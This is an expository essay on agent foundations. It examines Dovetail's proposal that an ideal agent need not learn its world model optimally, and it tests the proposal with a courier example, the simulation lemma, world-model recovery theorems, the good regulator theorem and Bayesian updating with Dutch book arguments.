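# Whether an ideal agent should learn its world model optimally

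## What an ideal agent is, and the proposal to leave learning out

An ideal agent is a theoretical description of a system that pursues its goals as well as anything could. Researchers use it as a standard for assessing real agents such as people, animals and computer programs. The most common version is the expected-utility maximiser of economics and decision theory, which has a model of its world, some values and a way of planning. Theories of ideal agency differ in how they treat learning. Real agents have to learn how their world works, and a theorist can either include optimal learning in the ideal or assume that the agent has a good model without specifying where the model came from.

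The choice is still open in agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, mainly for AI safety. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) noted that some people in the field try to understand what an ideal agent should do, while others try to say which systems count as agents. Altair is interested in the second question, and he proposes to leave learning out.

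### A courier and two bridges

A courier has to take a parcel across a river before noon. Only one of the two bridges, north and south, is open. A sign at the last junction names the open one, but the council is slow to update it, so the sign is right nine days in ten.

The courier is the agent, and everything she interacts with (roads, river, sign) is her environment. Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the chance of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. She might be in either of two environments, one with the north bridge open and one with the south bridge open. These form the environment class, the set over which a theorist judges her performance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. She has four to choose from: always go north, always go south, follow the sign, or do the opposite of the sign.

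Let arriving on time have utility 1 and arriving late utility 0. A policy's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so she needs a probability for each environment. Suppose her prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing the sign, gives an 80% chance that the north bridge is open. Always going north then has an expected utility of 0.8, always going south 0.2, following the sign 0.9 and defying it 0.1. Following the sign is the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility under her prior.

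If the sign points south, her probability that the north bridge is open falls from 80% to a posterior of about 31%. In this calculation, called Bayesian updating, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of what she saw if that hypothesis were true (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for north, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for south), then rescales the results to sum to one.

Her world model is whatever she uses to predict the outcomes of the actions she could take, here a picture of two bridges with probabilities attached. The term is used in varying ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes learned simulators and video generators among the things called world models, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. Its environment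 has a finite set of states, and each action taken in a state has a fixed chance of leading to each possible next state. A world model is any approximation of those chances whose error stays below some bound ε. The allowance for error matters because hardly any agent could hold a perfect copy of its surroundings.

### One environment or many

Now suppose the courier's depot reliably tells her that the north bridge is open. A fixed list of actions (left at the junction, over the bridge, second door on the right) will always get her there on time, and she has nothing left to learn. Following the sign, which was the best policy before the depot told her, would make her late one day in ten. But if she followed the same list in the other environment, she would fail every time.

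An ideal agent for a single environment may therefore be rather dull. *Agent*, a page of the research wiki that Altair writes for his group, Dovetail, contains an informal argument that reliable success across many environments requires some kind of model. A sequence of actions that improves the state of the world in one environment could make it worse in another, so a system that succeeds reliably in all of them must be using its observations to determine which one it is in. The machine-learning researcher Jan Leike made the same distinction in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Someone who knew the true environment would choose the optimal policy for it, but the true environment is generally unknown, and the hard part is learning it while trying to collect rewards.

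Succeeding in a wide variety of environments does not by itself require an agent to have a model of them. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives the example of mazes without loops. There are infinitely many, and an agent can get through every one by following the left-hand wall, without knowing the layout.

Defining an ideal agent for a class of environments also requires weights on those environments. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, interprets such weights as the prior degree of belief that each environment is the true one. Equal weights are possible for two bridges but not for an infinite list of environments, because they could not sum to one. For an infinite list, Altair would favour something like weighting each environment by the length of its description. He also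 thinks the weights should be ones an agent could reasonably anticipate, and that uncomputable weights seem unfair.

### Ideal behaviour and ideal structure

So far we have defined the ideal agent only by its results. Suppose a second courier has never heard of the bridges. She follows instructions on a card to turn left if the sign points north and right if it points south. Her expected utility is 0.9, the same as that of the courier who reasons about which bridge is open, and an observer could not tell the two apart by what they do.

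Dovetail's *Ideal agent* rests on this difference. Ideal behaviour is relatively easy to define, for instance as attaining the maximum expected utility. Altair also wants to define ideal structure. He takes an agent to be a collection of parts, so this means finding the ideal representation of values, world model and planning. A utility maximiser in his sense is an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which ties rational preferences to expected utility, does not pick out such an algorithm because it concerns only an agent's choices, and the courier with the card would satisfy the theorem too.

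Altair does not expect this to produce a single ideal. There could be an ideal computable agent, or an agent that maximises utility given a simplified world model. An agent could also be ideal in some respects and not in others, which makes the proposal about learning possible.

### What Dovetail proposes

The proposal is only a few sentences long. Altair writes that Dovetail is not particularly interested in the process by which the agent learns its world model, and that its ideal agent therefore "doesn't need to 'ideally learn' the world model". He sets aside Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis, machine-learning results about convergence to a global optimum and, arguably, Bayesian updating itself. In *About this wiki*, Altair describes the wiki as a continual work in progress and asks readers to take its statements about agents as opinion. Others in the field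 disagree, including Vanessa Kosoy, whose "learning-theoretic agenda", included in LessWrong's *agent foundations* listing, treats learning as central.

*World model*, another page of the wiki, gives the reasons for leaving learning out. Most of the theory in the history of AI, from statistical learning theory to deep learning, has been about learning. Altair also observes that how practical it is to learn a world model accounts for a substantial part of what an agent can do. He presumably means that such an important subject already has plenty of people working on it, though on its face the observation is a reason to study learning. Either way, the argument would justify a researcher in working on something else, but it leaves open whether learning belongs in the ideal.

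His other, stronger reason is that he expects many of the results Dovetail wants to follow from the assumption that the agent has a reasonable world model, whether it started out with one or learned one by a process that is "not essential to specify". This is a conjecture about theorems that mostly do not exist yet, and it could turn out false. It looks right for some questions about the courier. Once her probability for the north bridge is 31%, she should go south, whether she got that number from Bayes' rule or from a colleague. The conjecture looks less safe for the question of whether she should stop and ask a passer-by, because the answer depends on how her probabilities would change with the reply.

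Altair adds his own caveat that world models have to be learnable from limited data and computing time, which significantly constrains what they could be. A courier might do very well with a model of every road in the country at every minute of the day, but she could never acquire it. So facts about learning limit which models a theory can sensibly assume, even if the theory leaves out the process of learning.

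The proposal also keeps some learning inside the world model and drops only the requirement that the agent learn in the best possible way. In his 2024 post, Altair describes an agent's world model as very roughly like Bayesian inference. It starts with no information about which world the agent is in and updates as observations arrive.

### The agent structure problem

Dovetail's main research problem helps explain why the group cares much more about what a model is than about how it arose. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019. John Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 bounty for a proof.

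Either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, a system's performance alone is enough to put a bound on how much of an agent it is inside. If it is essentially false, there can be systems that do reliably well in a wide range of environments without being agents, and Altair thinks these would be less dangerous. The conjecture is about finished systems, so the answer would be the same whether engineers trained the model into the system or wrote it by hand.

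In his version, Wentworth hopes to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of outcomes contains a world model and a search process. He means actual subsystems, so a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had them would not be enough for him. The model takes in observations, answers queries from the search, and interacts little with the rest of the system otherwise. One commenter replied with a planner that has no separate model. At each step it samples many candidate models and, for each one, adjusts its plan slightly towards what would work better under that model, in proportion to how well the model fits. The commenter argued that this planner never stores a best guess about the world but should still arrive at the same plan as an ordinary agent, using more computation. If that is right, good behaviour alone does not imply a separate world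 model, and a theorem would need some further premise, perhaps about efficiency.

The courier's card is the more familiar counterexample. In Altair's formalisation, one runs every policy in every environment, discards the policies that score badly, and asks how much agent structure the rest must have. Look-up tables like the card can be among those that remain. Altair therefore limits the length of the policy's description, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. A table covering ten two-way signs in succession needs 1,024 rows, and one covering thirty needs more than a billion. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) showed that even a table compressed as much as possible keeps growing with the number of cases it covers, whereas a program that computes the answers has a fixed length. A program that gives more right answers than a table of its size could hold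 is therefore not a table, but it is not necessarily an agent.

The proof in *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, gets a little further. It treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and lets the environment grow without end. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops that lead to different actions. The policy therefore has some structure, though according to the post, this is still far from agent structure.

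More is known about how much information good behaviour contains. Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue many goals, each a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They prove that such an agent's choices determine the environment's transition chances *P* to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

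For a transition that happens half the time, with chains of up to 51 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. Rare transitions can be missing altogether, and an agent that cares only about the next step need not encode anything. The proof uses only the agents' competence, whatever their training or architecture, although the paper describes them as having *learned* a model. It would also hold for a policy written by hand, which is some support for Altair's expectation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

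An agent with one goal needs much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) starts from complete ignorance about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. There are *mⁿ* fixed policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so finding out which one is optimal yields *n* log *m* bits of information. With eight states and four actions, that is 16 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 224 separate probabilities. The paper makes no claim about how an agent stores the information, so Wentworth's question about internal parts remains open.

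### Three meanings of learning optimally

Part of the disagreement may arise because "learning optimally" has at least three meanings. One is predicting as well as the data allow. The courier learns optimally in this sense, whatever her goals, if no one with the same prior and the same glimpse of the sign could give better odds on the bridges. The examples of ideal learning that Altair sets aside are mostly of this kind.

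Learning optimally can also mean learning as much as serves the agent's goals. The courier has no reason to find out how wide the bridge is, and may do better to stay uncertain than to spend twenty minutes asking a passer-by. Leike's agents face this trade-off all the time because they learn while they collect rewards. He points out that the Bayes-optimal policy does not explore general environment classes completely, which is a defect if the aim is accurate prediction but may be right if the aim is to maximize expected utility.

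Another ideal is to do the best possible with limited computation. The economist Herbert Simon wanted a theory of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Russell and Subramanian (1995) formalised a similar idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defining the best agent as the best program for a given machine in a given kind of environment. A courier with three seconds to decide at the junction may do better with the card than with Bayes' rule. Altair's proposal allows for learning only in this setting, through his caveat about limited data and computing time.

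An agent could meet one of these standards and fail another, and a theory might safely leave out learning in one sense but depend on it in another. The eight cases below test the proposal against all three.

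## An agent that already has its world model

The case for leaving learning out should be strongest for an agent that starts with a complete and correct model of its environment, because such an agent only has to plan. It is harder to say how much the agent could lose by planning with a slightly wrong model, because Altair assumes only that the model is reasonable.

### Planning in a known environment

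The standard setting for this kind of planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *T*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) of moving to state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward *R*(*s*,*a*) for each step, and a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1. The agent always knows its current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on that state and the action. It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by *gᵗ*. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when *g* is 0.9 and about 90% when *g* is 0.99. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−*g*), which is 10 when *g* is 0.9 and 100 when *g* is 0.99.

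Suppose the courier now has a cargo bike, which each morning is either working or broken. When it works, she can make a full round for a reward of 1, after which the bike breaks with probability 0.2, or a light round for a reward of 0.8, which never breaks it. When it is broken, she spends the day in the workshop for no reward, and the bike works again the next morning. Her discount factor is 0.9.

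The value of a state is the most she can expect to collect from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+g\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state, for whichever action makes that total largest. A broken bike is worth 0.9 times as much as a working one, because the courier loses only a day. A working bike has a value of 8.47 if she always makes full rounds and 0.8/(1−0.9), or 8, if she always makes light rounds, so she should make full rounds. For problems with many states, a computer can start by giving every state a value of zero and then apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most *g*, so the values converge.

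The calculation uses the number 0.2 but doesn't depend on where it came from, so in this setting Altair is right that a theorist can leave out the model's history.

### How accurate the model has to be

A wrong figure reduces what the courier collects only if it changes her plan. If she wrongly believes that a full round breaks the bike with probability 0.25, she will value full rounds at 8.16, still choose them, and lose nothing. If she believes the probability is 0.3, she will value them at 7.87, switch to light rounds, and collect 8 instead of 8.47.

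Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave a general guarantee, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It applies when the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and when, for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most *e* in total. If a courier believes her bike has a 0.205 chance of breaking and the true chance is 0.2, *e* is 0.01, because she is wrong by 0.005 about the bike breaking and by another 0.005 about it surviving.

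Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof. Take one fixed policy. Let *P* and *V* be its true transition probabilities and values, and let *P̂* and *V̂* be the ones in the model. Writing the Bellman equation for each and subtracting gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=g\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+g\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s)-\hat P(s'|s)\big]\hat V(s')$$

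The first sum carries back errors from later steps. It cannot exceed *D*, the largest gap between true and modelled value in any state. The second sum is the new error from this step. The modelled values lie between 0 and 1/(1−*g*), and the differences in probability cancel out overall, so this sum is at most half of that range times *e*. Hence

$$D\le gD+\frac{g\,e}{2(1-g)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{g\,e}{2(1-g)^2}$$

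This bounds the error in judging a single policy. A planner compares policies, and can go wrong twice, by underrating the best policy by up to *D* and overrating the one it picks by up to *D*. Planning in the wrong model therefore loses at most

$$\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}$$

With *e* = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. If the discount factor is instead 0.99, the loss is at most 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing. A model that is good enough for an agent with a short horizon may therefore be useless, as far as this guarantee goes, for one that cares about the distant future.

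Lobel and Parr point out that part of the trouble lies in the proof, which counts a further share *e* of the probability as misplaced at every step, until the total is more probability than there is. They instead track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions, which is at least (1−*e*/2)ᵗ after *t* steps, and obtain the smallest possible bound on the error in evaluating one policy. Doubling this bound for planning gives about 0.86 out of 10 and 66 out of 100 in the two cases above.

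The rest of the problem is real, as a variation on their worst case shows. Suppose the courier must sign on permanently with one of two depots, each of which pays 1 a day. The east depot will never close. The west depot has a 0.5% chance each day of closing for good, after which she would earn nothing. Her model swaps the two risks, so *e* is only 0.01, and she signs on with the west depot. She loses about 0.43 out of 10 in expected discounted pay if her discount factor is 0.9, and 33 out of 100 if it is 0.99.

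A theory therefore can't use a single level of accuracy to define a reasonable model for every agent. To keep the guaranteed loss below 1% of the maximum, *e* must be no more than about 0.0011 at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.0001 at 0.99. If the courier had to estimate the chance of a breakdown by counting, she would need around half a million full rounds to get a typical error as small as the first figure, and more than 60 million for the second. But to choose between full and light rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, she only needs to know that the chance is below 0.278, and a hundred or so rounds would usually be enough to show that.

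### Being right only where it matters

The lemma requires accuracy in every state, which is more than most agents need. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) includes a version that averages the model's error over the states and actions a policy leads to, so mistakes about places the agent never goes don't count. But those mistakes can still mislead a planner. Suppose the courier's model wrongly shows a short cut as a dead end. She will plan a route around it and arrive later than she could have, even if her model is perfect along the route she takes. The guarantee for planning therefore also requires the model to be accurate where the best policy would have gone.

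*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that better mathematics will not help much more, and that any improvement must come from changing what the model learns to get right. Grimm (2020) had already proposed one such change in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A Bellman update takes any guess at the values of the states and computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a given policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of guesses if they produce the same update for every policy and guess in those sets.

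Either a puncture or a snapped chain would put the courier's bike in the workshop for a day. A model in which every breakdown is a puncture would therefore make poor predictions but still give each of her plans the correct value. Grimm argues that agents with limited memory should use it for models that are useful in this way, and that this principle helps explain the success of programs such as DeepMind's game-playing MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that the classical ways of learning a model ignore how it will be used, and so may spend effort on irrelevant detail.

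Such a model is safe only as long as the agent's goals stay within the set it was made for. If the depot asks the courier to order next year's inner tubes, she will need to know how many of the breakdowns are punctures. A model that must produce the same updates as the full model for all policies and all guesses can't leave anything out. If a guess gives one state a value of 1 and every other state 0, we can work out the probability of reaching that state from the update, so two models that agree on every update must contain the same probabilities.

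Value equivalence complicates the proposal slightly, because a theorist who leaves out how the agent got its model still needs the agent's values to judge whether the model is good enough. Value equivalence also separates two of the meanings of optimal learning, because the model that best predicts the data may not be the one that best serves the agent.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

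The results so far start from a model and describe how well the agent will do with it. Richens and colleagues do the reverse, as the previous section explained. Their proof contains a procedure for recovering the environment's transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices.

Besides finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, they assume there are at least two actions and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and never randomises. Its goal can be a chain of sub-goals or an either-or goal, which requires completing any one of several such chains. As before, δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible.

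An experimenter who sees only the courier's choices could use the following procedure to find the probability that a full round breaks her bike.

1. He fixes a number of full rounds, say 50, and a threshold *k*, starting at zero.
2. He gives the courier an either-or goal. She can ring her bell and then succeed if at most *k* of her next 50 full rounds end in a breakdown, or sound her horn and then succeed if more than *k* do.
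3. He notes whether she rings the bell or sounds the horn. This first action commits her to one of the two outcomes.
4. He raises *k* by one and asks again, until she switches from the horn to the bell. He divides the *k* at which she switched by 50, and that is his estimate.

This works because the courier cannot influence how many of the 50 rounds end in a breakdown. She can improve her chances only by picking the likelier outcome at the start. If the true probability is 0.2, the chance of more than nine breakdowns is 56% and the chance of more than ten is 42%. A perfect courier therefore switches at ten, and the estimate is exactly 0.2. In a larger environment the agent would have to return to the same state before each trial, but it can always do so eventually, and the goals have no deadline.

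A less reliable courier may switch a little early or late. With a δ of 0.3, she could switch at nine, ten or eleven, so the estimate would lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The error bound from the previous section is 0.07 here, because a goal with 50 trials is a chain of 101 sub-goals. The experimenter recovers the whole table of probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at the goals the experimenter sets.

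Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on the shortest goals, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents on long ones. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure still worked well on average.

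The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents were model-based. Each had estimated a table of probabilities from its training steps and planned with it, so the experiment tested whether the procedure could recover a model already known to exist. Longer goals also stopped reducing the error after a point. For agents trained for 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, however long the goals became. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own tables. Agents trained for 10,000 steps observed each action in each state roughly 100 times. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error the experimenters found. If the tables were the source, the procedure recovered what the agents believed, and the amount they had learned limited how well those beliefs matched the environment. Richens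 and colleagues similarly prove that if an agent does well according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is true.

### Why one-step agents escape

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the next step, because that agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. A courier who crosses the north bridge because it is more likely to be open makes the same choice whether the odds are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

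Richens and colleagues prove that no method could do better for these agents. They consider environments in which every action has the same effect. All actions are then equally good, so any pattern of choices is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, and the choices can't be used to narrow those probabilities down. Longer goals avoid this because a condition like "at most *k* times out of 50" turns a question about the size of a probability into one about which of two outcomes is likelier.

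If two features of the world change together, a table of transition probabilities can be correct without showing which of them causes the other. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can achieve every goal in its own environment without this causal knowledge, but would need it to adapt to sufficiently varied changes in the environment. Whether a model is complete therefore depends on whether the environment may change.

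### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes, a researcher at Dovetail, removed two of the assumptions. If the courier chooses between bell and horn at random, the experimenter has to find which one she is more likely to choose. She can now hedge between the outcomes, so her choices carry less information. For a transition that happens half the time, with 50 trials and a δ of 0.1, the upper bound on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

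The extension also requires δ to be below one half. When δ is one half, a courier can meet the standard by tossing a fair coin to choose between bell and horn, since she then picks the likelier outcome half the time. Her behaviour is the same for every *k*, so the experimenter learns nothing from it.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds for agents that see only part of their environment, even if every state looks identical to them. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires, perhaps without noticing that it has succeeded. Only its first decision matters, and for that it has to know which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals concern only what the agent can see. In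 that case, if all states look the same, an agent can be optimal even though its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. An either-or goal about 50 rounds can cover a huge number of sequences, since exactly ten breakdowns can occur in more than ten billion orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one breakdown or a run of safe rounds. If the breakdown probability is 0.2, a perfect courier would choose seven safe rounds in a row (21%) over a single breakdown (20%), but would choose the breakdown over eight safe rounds (17%). Those two choices place the breakdown probability between 0.188 and 0.204. As the goals get longer, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

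### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that responds to a system to control some outcome, as a heating controller might respond to the weather to control a room's temperature. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system.

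Their theorem is weaker than the title. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* states that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and has no unnecessary randomness, its action is a function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. The outcome only has to be predictable, not desirable, so a heating controller that reliably holds a room at 350°F would count as good. Richens and colleagues object that a regulator could take the same action in every state and still count as a model, even though its action would carry no information about the state. One commenter on the explanation objected that the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because it measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather.

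In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth called the original title perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. On his reading, the proof shows that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts based on that state, but not that the regulator does this internally. He proposed a modified theorem to close some of the gaps.

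Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that the model need not be inside the regulator. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives sensory input. The beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem applies broadly, even to systems that seem to manage without any model. But a model that exists only in an observer's interpretation does little to help identify the parts of an agent.

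### Whether learning can be left out of this case

The simulation lemma is a good example of the kind of result Altair hopes for. If the agent's model is accurate to within *e*, the lemma limits how much the agent can lose. This limit holds however the agent acquired the model, and so does the recovery theorem.

Richens and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from their theorem. If an agent cannot be good at many long goals without an accurate model, then training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model, and the limits of learning also limit what agents can do. This is a strong argument against ignoring learning when building agents, but a weaker one against a theory of ideal agents, which may describe something nobody can build. Altair already concedes part of the argument by adding the caveat that models have to be learnable.

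A more serious gap is that the recovery theorem does not identify a world model as a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. A large enough look-up table would pass the experimenter's test just as well as a courier who calculates. The theorem therefore supports the assumption that a competent agent has the information in a world model. It does not support the further assumption, which matters for the agent structure problem, that this information is stored in one place where a planner consults it.

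In all these results, the environment's probabilities are also fixed, and the agent never has reason to revise them. Suppose two couriers both put the chance of a breakdown at 20%, one after seeing a single breakdown in five full rounds and the other after seeing a thousand in five thousand. They make the same plan today. If each then has three breakdowns in three rounds and estimates the chance from the overall frequency, the first courier's estimate rises to 50% and she switches to light rounds, while the second's barely changes and she keeps her plan. A theorist could still ignore where the couriers got their figures, but only if the couriers' models also specified how far each figure should move in response to new evidence. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for that.

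## Bayesian updating over a short list of hypotheses

A Bayesian agent needs a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When the list is short, a person can do the arithmetic by hand, and a proof of a few lines shows that the agent will predict almost as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

### Eight heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A learner doesn't know which, so she gives each hypothesis a prior of one third. She tosses the coin ten times and gets eight heads. If the chance of heads is *q*, the probability of her exact sequence of results is *q*⁸(1−*q*)². She then updates as the courier did at the junction, dividing by a total of 0.00256.

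| Chance of heads | Probability of her results | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000005 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00033 | 12.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.00671 | 0.00224 | 87.3% |

Her prediction for the next toss is a mixture, meaning the average of the three hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posteriors. The mixture gives heads a chance of about 76%, a little below 80% because the coin may still be fair. She would get the same figures by updating after every toss, since the order of the multiplications doesn't matter.

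The calculation also shows how far her opinion should move after further tosses, which the two couriers with equal estimates but unequal experience needed to know. Two tails in a row would now cut her probability for the 0.8 hypothesis from 87% to 52%. If she had seen 80 heads in 100 tosses instead, the same two tails would cut her odds for 0.8 over 0.5 from about 235 million to one to 38 million to one, and her predictions would hardly change.

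She can do this without storing the hypotheses. The posterior depends only on how many heads and tails she has seen, so a machine with two counters and one formula would make identical predictions. As with the courier's card, good behaviour doesn't show how the learner works internally.

### A limit on the total loss

A common way to score a forecast is by its logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If it rains, the loss is 0.22 for a forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance, 0.69 for one who gave it 50%, and 4.6 for one who gave it 1%. Because the probabilities of successive results multiply, their losses add, and the total loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

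Let *wₖ* be the prior of hypothesis *k* and *Pₖ*(*x*) the probability of a sequence *x* under that hypothesis. The mixture's probability for the sequence is the sum of *wₖPₖ*(*x*) over all the hypotheses. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$M(x)=\sum_j w_jP_j(x)\;\ge\; w_kP_k(x)$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\ln M(x)\;\le\;-\ln P_k(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w_k}$$

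The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who used hypothesis *k* from the beginning. With three equal priors, the learner's extra loss cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. This limit applies to the total over all tosses, so after a thousand tosses her average extra loss is at most 0.0011.

In the ten tosses above, the mixture's loss is 5.97 and the 0.8 hypothesis's loss is 5.00. The difference, 0.96, is the logarithm of the 0.8 hypothesis's posterior divided by its prior. This relation always holds, and it gives another way to see the limit, because a posterior can't rise above 1.

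The proof holds for every sequence and every hypothesis on the list, even if the coin isn't random and none of the hypotheses is true. No other method could offer a better guarantee for all three hypotheses at once. To keep the extra loss below ln 3 by some fixed margin in each case, a predictor would have to give every sequence more than a third of the probability that each hypothesis gives it. But in a long run of tosses, the three hypotheses place almost all their probability on different sequences, those with about 20%, 50% and 80% heads, so the predictor's probabilities would add up to more than one.

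A learner can only improve the guarantee for one hypothesis by making it worse for another. If she gives the 0.8 hypothesis a prior of 90% and the others 5% each, the limits become 0.1 and 3.0. The prior can matter a great deal early on. With a prior of 1% for the 0.8 hypothesis and the rest split equally between the others, the same eight heads in ten would leave her 88% sure that the coin is fair. If she gives a hypothesis a prior of zero, no evidence can raise its probability.

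### A bookmaker who knows the plan

The bound shows that a Bayesian learner predicts well, but not that a rational agent must update this way. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization and have several arguments that a rational agent must follow it. The best known is the diachronic Dutch book argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller reported in print in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together are certain to lose her money.

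Suppose the learner hasn't yet tossed the coin. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule would raise her probability for the 0.8 hypothesis from 33% to 53% (eight fifteenths), but she plans to raise it only to 40%. A bookmaker who knows her plan can proceed as follows.

1. Before the toss, he sells her a ticket for £16. It pays £30 if the coin's chance of heads is 0.8, and he will refund the price if the toss is tails. She considers this fair, because £16 is eight fifteenths of £30.
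2. He also sells her, for £2, a ticket that pays £4 if the toss is heads.
3. If the toss is heads, he buys the first ticket back for £12. She now considers that price fair, because it is 40% of £30.

After heads, she loses £4 on the first ticket and makes £2 on the second. After tails, she gets her £16 back and loses £2, so she is £2 worse off either way. If she had planned to move too far instead of not far enough, the bookmaker could have made the opposite trades.

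The argument assumes that she accepts any bet she considers fair, that each extra pound is worth the same to her, and that she knows in advance what she might learn and has a fixed response to each possibility. Pettigrew (2019) explains in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* that, with fixed responses, a bookmaker of this kind can exploit her if and only if she does not conditionalize.

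Pettigrew also shows that without the assumption of a fixed response, the Dutch book argument requires only that the agent become certain of what she has learned. Suppose she hasn't decided whether to give the 0.8 hypothesis 43% or 63% after heads, with the difference coming from the fair-coin hypothesis. Bayes' rule permits neither. But her present probabilities are a weighted average of the ones she might end up with, and Pettigrew proves that in such cases no bookmaker can guarantee a profit.

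Another worry is that the same kind of argument can also support wrong conclusions. A similar set of bets seems to establish the Reflection Principle, which says that a person's present opinion should match the one she expects to hold later. But someone who expects to be drunk tonight, and sure that she can drive, shouldn't be sure of it now. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* finds that a test meant to separate the good arguments of this type from the bad fails in some cases of self-doubt.

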